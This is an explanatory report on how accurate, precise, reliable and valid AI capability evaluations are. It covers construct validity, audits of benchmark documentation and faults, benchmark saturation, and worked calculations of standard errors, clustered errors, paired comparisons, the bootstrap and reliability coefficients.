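# Validity and precision of new AI capability evaluation methods compared with established benchmarks

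## What accuracy, precision, reliability and validity mean for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do. Developers evaluate new models before releasing them, companies compare models before buying, and governments want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most evaluations produce a number, which is useful only if it measures something real and chance has not affected it too much. Anyone who proposes a new evaluation method has to show both, and so do the makers of the older tests it is compared with.

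### From a model's answers to a score

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest case, the tasks are exam questions, called items. The evaluator gives the model each item in a set format, perhaps with an instruction to reply with a single letter. A program compares the reply with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The score is the average, which equals the share of correct answers. Models often answer the same item differently on different attempts, so careful evaluators run each item several times.

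Other tasks need different scoring methods. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a web browser. It might be asked to change a flight booking, and a program would then check whether the right booking exists. When many different answers could be good, a person or another model grades the work against written criteria.

Every score depends on a set of choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, lists them as which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to grade the output. Changing any of these may change the score even if the model stays the same. For this reason, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability, not a direct reading of it. Capability here means what a system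 can do under stated conditions.

Several newer methods drop the fixed exam or the share of correct answers as the score. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a statistical model predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Combined indices merge the results of many benchmarks into one number. Shortened tests keep a small number of informative items and estimate the results on the rest, usually with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. AI judges are language models that grade the work of other language models. In tests of judged professional work, experienced people compare a model's report or design with a professional's. Randomised trials assign AI help at random and measure how much difference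 it makes. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to follow instructions.

### Two kitchen scales

If you weighed a bag holding exactly 1,000 g of flour five times on each of two kitchen scales, one might read 1,200 g every time, give or take a gram. We'll call this the offset scale. The other, the jumpy scale, might read 930, 1,080, 1,010, 960 and 1,020 g.

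Accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. Precision is how little it would vary by chance if someone repeated it. The offset scale is precise but inaccurate. The jumpy scale is imprecise, but its five readings average exactly 1,000 g, and even the worst, which is 80 g off, is closer to the true weight than any reading from the offset scale. The offset scale's extra 200 g is a systematic error, or bias, which is always in the same direction. Weighing the bag a thousand more times wouldn't remove it, because averaging reduces only random scatter.

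A cook who knows that a scale reads 200 g too high can subtract the error, but finding the error takes a weight that somebody has already certified. Without one, the cook can only compare imperfect scales with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* raises the worry that the scales might all share a bias, in which case their agreement would not show that they are accurate. The error does no harm in some jobs, such as finding out which of two bags is heavier, because it adds the same 200 g to both readings.

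Reliability is the share of the variation in readings between objects that reflects real differences rather than chance, so it depends on the objects being weighed as well as on the scale. Suppose the jumpy scale's chance error is typically about 50 g. Among bags whose true weights typically differ from their average by 500 g, about 99% of the variation in readings reflects real differences. Among apples whose true weights typically differ from their average by 20 g, only about 14% does, and the order in which the scale ranks them is mostly luck. The offset scale's reliability is near 100% for both bags and apples, so high reliability is not evidence that a scale has no systematic error.

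Validity concerns what someone concludes from a measurement. A scale may weigh a melon perfectly, but a shopper who judges the melon's ripeness by its weight is making a mistake that no repair to the scale will fix. Scales are an imperfect comparison for AI benchmarks, though. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that rulers and scales measure a definite quantity, whereas benchmarks measure abstract concepts indirectly. Unlike weight, "reasoning" has no agreed unit, and people who build tests of it may not mean the same thing by the word.

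### The same faults in two AI tests

Caban (2026) reports in *Measurement Without Validity* that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. Rerunning the test would give an idle agent much the same score, so the result is precise but far too high, like the kitchen scale's reading. This error is worse than the scale's 200 g offset because it doesn't affect every agent equally. It adds 38 points to the score of an agent that can do none of the tasks and nothing to the score of one that can do them all. The gap between them shrinks, and subtracting a constant from every score would not restore that gap.

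As an example of the jumpy scale, suppose a test has 50 excellent questions, drawn at random from all the questions an examiner might fairly have asked. A model that could answer 60% of all those questions might get 54% on one draw and 68% on another. Both results would be unsurprising, because the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 7 percentage points. Over many draws, the average would settle at 60%.

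Whether this scatter matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions even when the data can't show a difference between them on the wider set. A score published only as a percentage doesn't show which kind of performance the publisher meant.

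Real evaluations mix both faults. The oldest model in educational testing writes an observed score φ as φ = θ + ε, a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages zero. Jo and Wilson argue that this is too kind to AI systems, whose results also shift with the phrasing of the question (x), the model's settings (h) and the surrounding context (c). They write

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε.

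The added terms are offsets. A benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, so every run repeats whatever shift that phrasing caused. More attempts therefore reduce ε but not s(x).

### Kinds of validity

Whether a test measures what its makers intend is a harder question, and the vocabulary for it comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before selling a psychological test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), considered tests of attributes such as anxiety, for which there is no accepted measure to compare the test against. They called a postulated attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity now means how well a measurement captures the concept its makers say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl held that the evidence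 for it has to come from many different sources, and they wanted validity reported as a matter of degree rather than as a simple verdict of "valid".

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items fairly sample what the tester cares about, and one can inspect it by reading the items. A coding benchmark would have better content validity if its makers listed the tasks programmers really do and drew items from across the list, instead of keeping only the tasks a program can grade. Public benchmarks as a whole are a poor sample of the capabilities that matter for regulation. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities named in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up, and no question covered abilities such as evading human oversight. Trials with people can have the same flaw. *Principles and Guidelines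 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of outcomes that cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added the condition that the other measures should work differently. On their account, agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, agreement between two very different ones shows validity, and most real comparisons fall somewhere between. If a multiple-choice reasoning test and a test that asks for written arguments ranked forty models in nearly the same order, that would count for both. Two multiple-choice tests in agreement would count for less, since both might be picking up a knack for multiple choice. On the other side of the ledger, *Establishing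 Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) considers a model with very high reasoning scores and very low scores for working memory. Theory says the two abilities go together, so the mismatch counts against the scores. (Or against the theory, which psychologists developed for people.)

A test also needs discriminant validity, which means it should agree less with measures of different concepts than with measures of the same one. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a social intelligence test. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with the matching subtests of a general mental alertness test at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The social intelligence test was therefore not measuring a separate ability.

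A modern counterpart is BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that developers use to test models for bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that ranking models by the share of BBQ questions they answer correctly gives an order closer to that of reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias, and BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in a commercial release. A bias test would pass this validity check if its ranking closely matched those of other bias tests and only loosely matched those of reasoning tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* requires no correlation at all between reasoning and social intelligence, which seems too strict for AI because a larger and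 better-trained model tends to improve at most things at once.

A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts results that weren't used to build it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer cares about a block-manipulation test only if it predicts something that matters on the job. An AI test would show predictive validity if this spring's scores forecast which models did best on new client work in the autumn. Some of the evidence so far is discouraging. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which real people from four countries played that role in a set of retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Changing only the simulator moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Even if graders agreed perfectly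 about every simulated conversation, the score would still mislead a shop about how agents perform with its real customers.

### Why researchers keep proposing new methods

Benchmarks become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, meaning that the leading models scored so close together near the top that the test no longer separated them. As the real differences between models shrink, the same amount of noise hides them.

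Akhtar and colleagues quantified this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. From this ratio, R, they calculated an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The 29 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more. Because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, it can also be high for a test on which every leading model is stuck at 30%. They call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

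The "nearly half" figure depends on one choice in the calculation. To keep huge tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. For a 1,000-item test with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 89%, their formula gives an index of about 0.85, which is saturated. With all 1,000 items counted, the index would be below 0.01, in the least saturated of their five bands. The choice affects the order of the benchmarks less. When Akhtar and colleagues counted items in full, the order stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

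Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation once the analysis accounted for other properties. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. The rate among the newer benchmarks may matter more than the difference between age groups. If more than four in ten saturate within two years, writing harder questions delays saturation only briefly, and a scale with no maximum score, such as a time horizon, becomes attractive.

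Saturation (scores crowding near the top of a test) may mean that models have mastered the task, if the test was valid. But validity is hard to establish, and this applies to every benchmark that a newer method might be compared with.

### The circularity problem

The standard way to validate a new test is to compare it with an older one that has already been validated. Desai and colleagues point out that AI has few such benchmarks, if any, so the older benchmark may itself be invalid. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for validity are only beginning to emerge.

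The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of the same construct don't correlate as expected, nobody can tell from the correlation whether the problem is with one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. A strong correlation isn't much better as evidence of validity, because both scores may depend on the same irrelevant skill.

Their example of an escape was the thermometer. People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold, and they took the mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with that sense. They came to trust it because different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same mark, and a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. By then touch was no longer the standard. A new AI evaluation method starts in the same position as the thermometer. The benchmarks available for checking it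 may be less valid than the method itself, and a correlation with them cannot show which of the two is flawed.

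## What audits show about how benchmarks are validated

Agreement with an established benchmark supports a new evaluation method only to the extent that the benchmark itself is valid, so it matters how carefully benchmark makers check their own work. In the broadest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read the papers that introduced 445 benchmarks for language models.

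### How the experts reviewed 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. Many of these only used benchmarks to show that a new technique worked, so the team used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to pick out the papers that seemed to introduce a benchmark. It kept 522, and the experts rejected 77 of those by hand. To check the automated step, the team sorted 50 randomly chosen papers by hand. Nine belonged in the review, and the model had kept eight of them.

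The experts then answered a fixed set of questions, called a codebook, about each paper. The questions cover the phenomenon the authors want to measure, the task they give the model, the metric they use to score its answers and the claims they make from the results. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

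| What Bean and colleagues found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Tasks include complete real-world work | under 10% |
| Authors draw at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| Authors compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Authors compare models with people | 32.4% |
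| Authors give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Authors report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured what users want. Evidence from outside the test is much rarer: the counts in Bean and colleagues' appendix show that only 23 papers, about 5%, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues report a figure of 31.2% for such comparisons, but most of those papers qualified because the benchmark was itself realistic.

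Sampling was also weak. Of the benchmarks audited, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. A large benchmark built this way can give a precise score for the wrong mix of tasks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the 16% figure doesn't mean the differences in the other papers are all noise. Some gaps between models are so large that no calculation would change the conclusion. When the gap is small, readers can't tell from the paper whether it is noise.

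Some of the review's own numbers are shaky. Two experts independently read each of 46 papers, and on average they gave the same answer 68% of the time. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, where random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. They also agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper assessed validity, a question with three possible answers, so the 53.4% is no more precise than "about half". The 16% is probably more reliable, since spotting a confidence interval takes less judgement, but Bean and colleagues give no agreement rate for that question.

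### The eight recommendations, applied to an imagined benchmark

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their findings. Suppose a team wants to build a 300-question test of how well models answer tenants' questions about their leases.

1. Define the phenomenon. The team might choose "giving the answer that the lease supports" and state that housing law and negotiation are outside the test. Finding a clause, calculating a date and noticing that two clauses conflict are different skills, so each gets its own score.
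2. Measure only that phenomenon. If models must reply in a strict data format, some will lose marks over a missing bracket. The team could test formatting separately, allow a retry and compare the program's marking with a person's.
3. Build a representative set of items. The leases that are easiest to download may all come from big letting agencies. It would be better to list the kinds of lease and question that tenants bring, then draw at random within each kind. Some questions should appear in several wordings, since models are sensitive to phrasing.
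4. Acknowledge the limits of reused material. Old law exams would be a cheap source, but an examiner's lease may contain exactly one planted problem. Bean and colleagues give a real parallel from AIME, a maths exam taken without a calculator. Its numbers suit easy arithmetic, so scores on it wouldn't predict how models cope with larger ones.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items get into a model's training data. The team could keep 100 questions secret and watch for models that do much better on the public 200. Evaluators can cause leaks too: *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models over a year.
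6. Use statistics to compare models. For a model that gets 70% of 300 questions right, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. The team should decide whether that is small enough for the differences it hopes to detect, and publish the error with the score.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail mainly on very long leases, however simple the question, the test is partly measuring how they handle long documents.
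8. Justify construct validity. The team sets out its reasoning from definition to score, explains how the test differs from existing legal benchmarks and admits its compromises.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they ask benchmark authors to explain any items they skip. They judged GSM8K generally valid for school maths even though its makers did no error analysis and contamination had probably raised scores. A bigger gap is that the checklist doesn't require a test of whether scores predict anything. The lease team could follow all eight recommendations without learning whether high-scoring models give real tenants better answers.

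### Why good practice is uncommon

Part of the explanation is that careful test-building brings little reward. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks (about 110 in the published version), found by starting from one well-known critique and following citations in both directions. More than half dated from 2023 or later. The studies link poor documentation to the low status of dataset work in a field that prizes building models. They also describe commercial pressure to post record scores, which gives companies a reason to train for the test.

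Eriksson and colleagues left out papers that merely proposed or used benchmarks, so their collection consists of criticism by design. It is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

### Faults in the tasks themselves

A benchmark's tasks can contain mistakes even when its paper describes a sound method. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks a task's instructions, software environment and scoring rule for faults. A typical fault is an instruction to "sort the records" when the scoring program accepts only one order, which the instructions don't specify.

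The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including some that five AI developers had used in recent model releases. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in maths, where answers are usually plain numbers, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety.

The agent makes mistakes as well, and Wang and colleagues compared its flags with three lists of known faults. For Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks done on a computer's command line, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had repaired, and 58% of its flags matched the list. For ScienceAgentBench it found 10 of 12, but only 41% of its flags matched. A rough correction multiplies the flagged share by the share of flags that matched and divides by the share of known faults found:

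- 25.7% × 0.58 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 22%
- 25.7% × 0.41 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 13%

These figures are probably too low, because some unmatched flags were real faults that the lists had missed. They are also crude, because the checks counted individual faults and covered only a few benchmarks. Even the lower figure would mean about one task in eight has a serious fault.

When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks flagged as faulty, average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a widely reported test of fixing software bugs, rose by 9.9% and the ranking of models changed. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

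### What developers report with new models

Most people see benchmark scores in developers' announcements, which usually give less detail than conference papers. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the answer length limit or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside groups' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' entries included none.

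Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Some of the gaps may come from the database, because they matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to the source that supplies much of this information. A benchmark outside that group would look badly documented even if its original paper documented it well.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that a reader could confirm 21% of them using only the information released with each claim. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The developers reported many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few from every report.

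A score that nobody can check may still be correct. Epoch AI reran GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and most developers' own figures closely matched its results. This is reassuring about developers' honesty, but only on one test that is easy to repeat. Agent tests depend on many more choices, and none of the agent results in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a recorded evaluation plan or limits. Outside checks are also scarce, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

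The larger problem may be what a score is said to measure. Bean and colleagues' experts nearly always found that a paper's claims fitted its own definition of the phenomenon. Claims in announcements are looser. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* cites Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.5, which presented a GPQA score of 87% as evidence of "graduate level reasoning", as other developers do. Epoch AI's reruns can confirm such a score, but they can't show that it measures graduate-level reasoning.

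### The measurements behind AI forecasts

Forecasters need even more from these scores because they extend past results years into the future. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast and became an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. One obvious approach would relate the computing power used to train each system to its METR time horizon, but only seven systems had public figures for both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate.

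Revising a benchmark can also make old and new results hard to compare. Costa compared, on a logarithmic scale, the time horizons of seven systems that had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measure. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, which is easy to correct for. The estimated slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a system with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjustment could mistake a change in the test for a change in AI. Seven systems are too few to settle the size of the effect. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems.

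The record also depends heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Those results cover 26 systems, with two time horizons for each, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. They all rest on the same collection of tasks, so an error in those tasks could affect all 52. Costa selected the systems for this analysis, so the 73% can't be generalised to AI evaluation as a whole.

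### How far audits can settle the question

An audit of papers measures only what authors reported. Benchmark developers may have spent months checking their questions and described that work in one sentence, or written a persuasive defence of a poor test. The 47% of papers without validity evidence therefore describe benchmarks of unknown validity, some of which are probably good.

Conference papers are also an incomplete sample of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review misses benchmarks published in specialist venues or released by companies without peer review. These may include some of the most important evaluations for deciding whether to release a model. The review also stops at 2024, so it misses many of the agent tests now in use. Wang and colleagues fill part of this gap by drawing on recent model releases, but they exclude tasks without a checkable answer,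 which leaves out much professional work.

Audits can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested safety benchmarks by making small changes to the questions and checking whether the scores changed. One change relabelled the answer options. On two of the five benchmarks, the new labels never reached the program that scored the models, so the relabelled questions were identical to the originals. The scores would have looked stable, and readers couldn't have spotted the mistake from the published numbers. The study covered only two small models, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

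An established benchmark can still be used to check a new evaluation if the new evaluation measures something close to what the benchmark's tasks cover. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of a maths score, which may be good evidence that a model can pass maths tests but poor evidence that it can reason in general. GSM8K would be a reasonable check on a new test of school arithmetic, but a weak one on a new test of general reasoning.

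When a new evaluation method disagrees with an established benchmark, the benchmark's reputation is not a reason to trust it over the new method. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include audit results, checks for leaked questions, a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful to someone validating a new method, because if the disagreement disappears when the faulty tasks are removed, the benchmark was probably the cause.

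## How to calculate the precision of a score

Two evaluations can disagree by chance, even if neither is flawed. Formulas that statisticians have used for decades show how much variation to expect from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, collects these formulas for AI testing and is the starting point for most current practice.

TASTE, a small and difficult benchmark, is a good worked example. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The correct answers come from the judgements of ten experienced safety researchers (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs.

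### The basic formula

Each item scores 1 or 0. If a model has probability p of getting a randomly drawn item right, the variance of one item's score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92) = 0.051, or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the interval 57% to 63%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

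The same formula gives the range of scores expected from guessing. Someone choosing at random would average 50%, with a standard error of 5.2 points, and would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues compared the models with this range and described Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. But Fable 5 had the highest score of the 19 models. A single guesser would get 55 or more of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. The 60% is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that Fable 5 can judge proposals at all.

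The formula is unreliable when a test is very small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets ten items out of ten, its calculated standard error is zero, even though ten items can't measure its accuracy exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warned against the usual method in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, because its intervals tend to be too narrow. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.) One alternative, the Wilson interval, gives 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. For Fable 5, the Wilson interval is 50% to 69%, which is almost the same as the usual one. The difference matters more on nearly saturated tests. For 90 right out of 92, the usual interval extends to 100.8%, which is above the maximum possible score.

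### Items that come in clusters

The basic formula for the standard error assumes that, once a model's average score is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Ten questions about the same passage break this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Evaluators call such a group a cluster. Miller found that accounting for clusters could more than triple the standard error on some popular tests.

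The first step in calculating a clustered standard error is to subtract the overall average from each item's score. These deviations are then added up within each cluster, and each cluster's total is squared. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items, n. A cluster contributes much more when its deviations all have the same sign than when they mostly cancel.

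TASTE has this problem because its 92 pairs use only 50 proposals. Before the final selection, one proposal appeared in 40 of 166 candidate pairs, so Baig and colleagues capped appearances at ten. A single misjudged proposal can still make a model get several pairs wrong. Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model, did surprisingly well, apparently because it did better on pairs containing the most common proposals. Its performance dropped noticeably without those pairs.

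If each cluster has m items and results within a cluster have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)r). With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.3, Fable 5's standard error would rise from 5.1 to 7.0 points, and its interval would become 46% to 74%. The 92 pairs would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real structure is more complicated because every pair belongs to two proposals.

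The labels are also clustered, because one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. If that researcher has unusual taste, about 40% of the benchmark reflects it.

### Why extra runs stop helping

Rerunning a test usually takes much less effort than writing new items, but it reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the items and a 30% chance on the rest, for an average of 60%. Each item's success rate differs from the average by 0.3, so the variance between items is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance between runs of the same item is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the easy half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the hard half, or 0.15 on average.

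The two variances add up to 0.24, which is also 0.6 × 0.4. The basic formula therefore covers both kinds of variation when each item has one result. If the evaluator runs each item K times, the formula becomes:

SE = √(0.09/n + 0.15/(nK))

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra items shrink both. The table compares two ways of spending the same number of attempts.

| Total attempts | Standard error if the evaluator repeats the same 92 items | Standard error if every attempt uses a new item |
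|---|---|---|
| 92 | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 184 | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 368 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 920 | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 9,200 | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |

No number of repeat runs on the 92 items would bring the standard error below 3.1 points, because the evaluator might have drawn unusually easy or hard items. Anyone who cares only about performance on those exact items can ignore that part of the error, and ten runs of each item would then give a standard error of about 1.3 points. A published error bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher says which kind of variation it covers.

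The best split between more questions and more runs depends on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring All the Noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of answers to individual questions to separate variation between runs from variation between questions. When Wang compared two models on the same questions, the variation between runs was usually larger. Averaging several runs can then be a good use of money, at least for the first few.

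Baig and colleagues asked each model about every pair of proposals four times, using both orders and two versions of the prompt, and averaged the answers into one verdict. Reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Averaging across both orders helps offset this bias, but repeating the question in one order would not, even a hundred times.

### Comparing two models on the same items

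Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), but this ignores useful information if both models answered the same items. A hard item usually lowers both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation due to item difficulty.

The paired method looks only at items where the results differ. If b items were right only for the first model and c only for the second, the difference in scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

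SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The method works equally well for two versions of one model. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, a net gain of about 11 pairs, which Baig and colleagues call a clear improvement. The unpaired method gives this 12-point difference a standard error of 7.3 points, so the interval includes zero. Under the paired method, the standard error depends on how many verdicts changed. If the extra effort corrected 11 wrong answers and changed nothing else, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval excludes zero. If 22 answers improved and 11 got worse, the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval just includes zero.

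Fable 5 also improved with more effort when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. This second test makes it less likely that the first improvement was luck, but it is only partly independent because it used the same proposals and labels.

Miller found that the correlation between leading models' results on individual questions was typically between 0.3 and 0.7. At those levels, pairing the results by question cuts the standard error of a difference by roughly 16% to 45% without requiring more data. Evaluators need the results for each question to do the pairing, which is a good reason to publish them.

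### The bootstrap

Some measurements have no convenient formula for their error. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the evaluator's own data:

1. Draw 92 pairs at random from the 92 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some pairs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

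For the share of items answered correctly, the bootstrap will give a standard error close to the formula's. It is more useful for a ratio, a median or a time horizon, where the formula may be awkward or unknown. It can also handle clustered items if the evaluator resamples whole clusters instead of single items.

Baig and colleagues used the clustered version when they studied agreement between researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three proposals for each of 45 research questions, and they resampled the questions. When they plotted the range of model scores expected from guessing, they assumed that the pairs were independent. They also reported intervals of about ±10 points for individual models, close to what the basic formula gives, and cautioned that intervals this wide make it difficult to compare models. If shared proposals have as large an effect as in the illustration above, the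 true intervals are even wider.

Resampling can't add variety that the original data lacks. A bootstrap over TASTE's 92 pairs reuses the same 50 proposals and the same few researchers' labels, so it can't show how much a score would change if other researchers had provided the labels. A bootstrap also tends to understate uncertainty when there are only a handful of items or clusters, because a sample that small misses much of the variation in the population it came from.

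### The reliability coefficient

As with the jumpy kitchen scale, which could rank bags by weight but not apples, a test's reliability depends on how much the models differ. The coefficient is:

reliability = 1 − (error variance/variance of the models' scores)

The 19 models' scores on TASTE ranged from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would produce a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The estimated reliability is therefore about zero, and the order of the models could be entirely due to chance.

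That reliability estimate may be a little too low. All the models judged the same pairs, so if they tend to make the same mistakes, chance in the choice of pairs moves their scores together and explains less of the spread between them. If the models' results on individual pairs had a correlation of 0.4, the estimated reliability would be about 0.4, which is still too low for ranking them well.

Reliability would be higher with more items or a more varied group of models. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, 92 items would give a reliability of about 0.48 and 1,000 items about 0.91. If the standard deviation were 15 points, even 92 items would give about 0.9. An evaluator can therefore inflate a published reliability figure by adding a few very weak models.

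*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as how spread out different models' scores are, and its noise as how much a model's score varies between steps late in training. The study covered 30 benchmarks and 375 models. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were better at predicting, from small models, which training choices would work best in larger ones.

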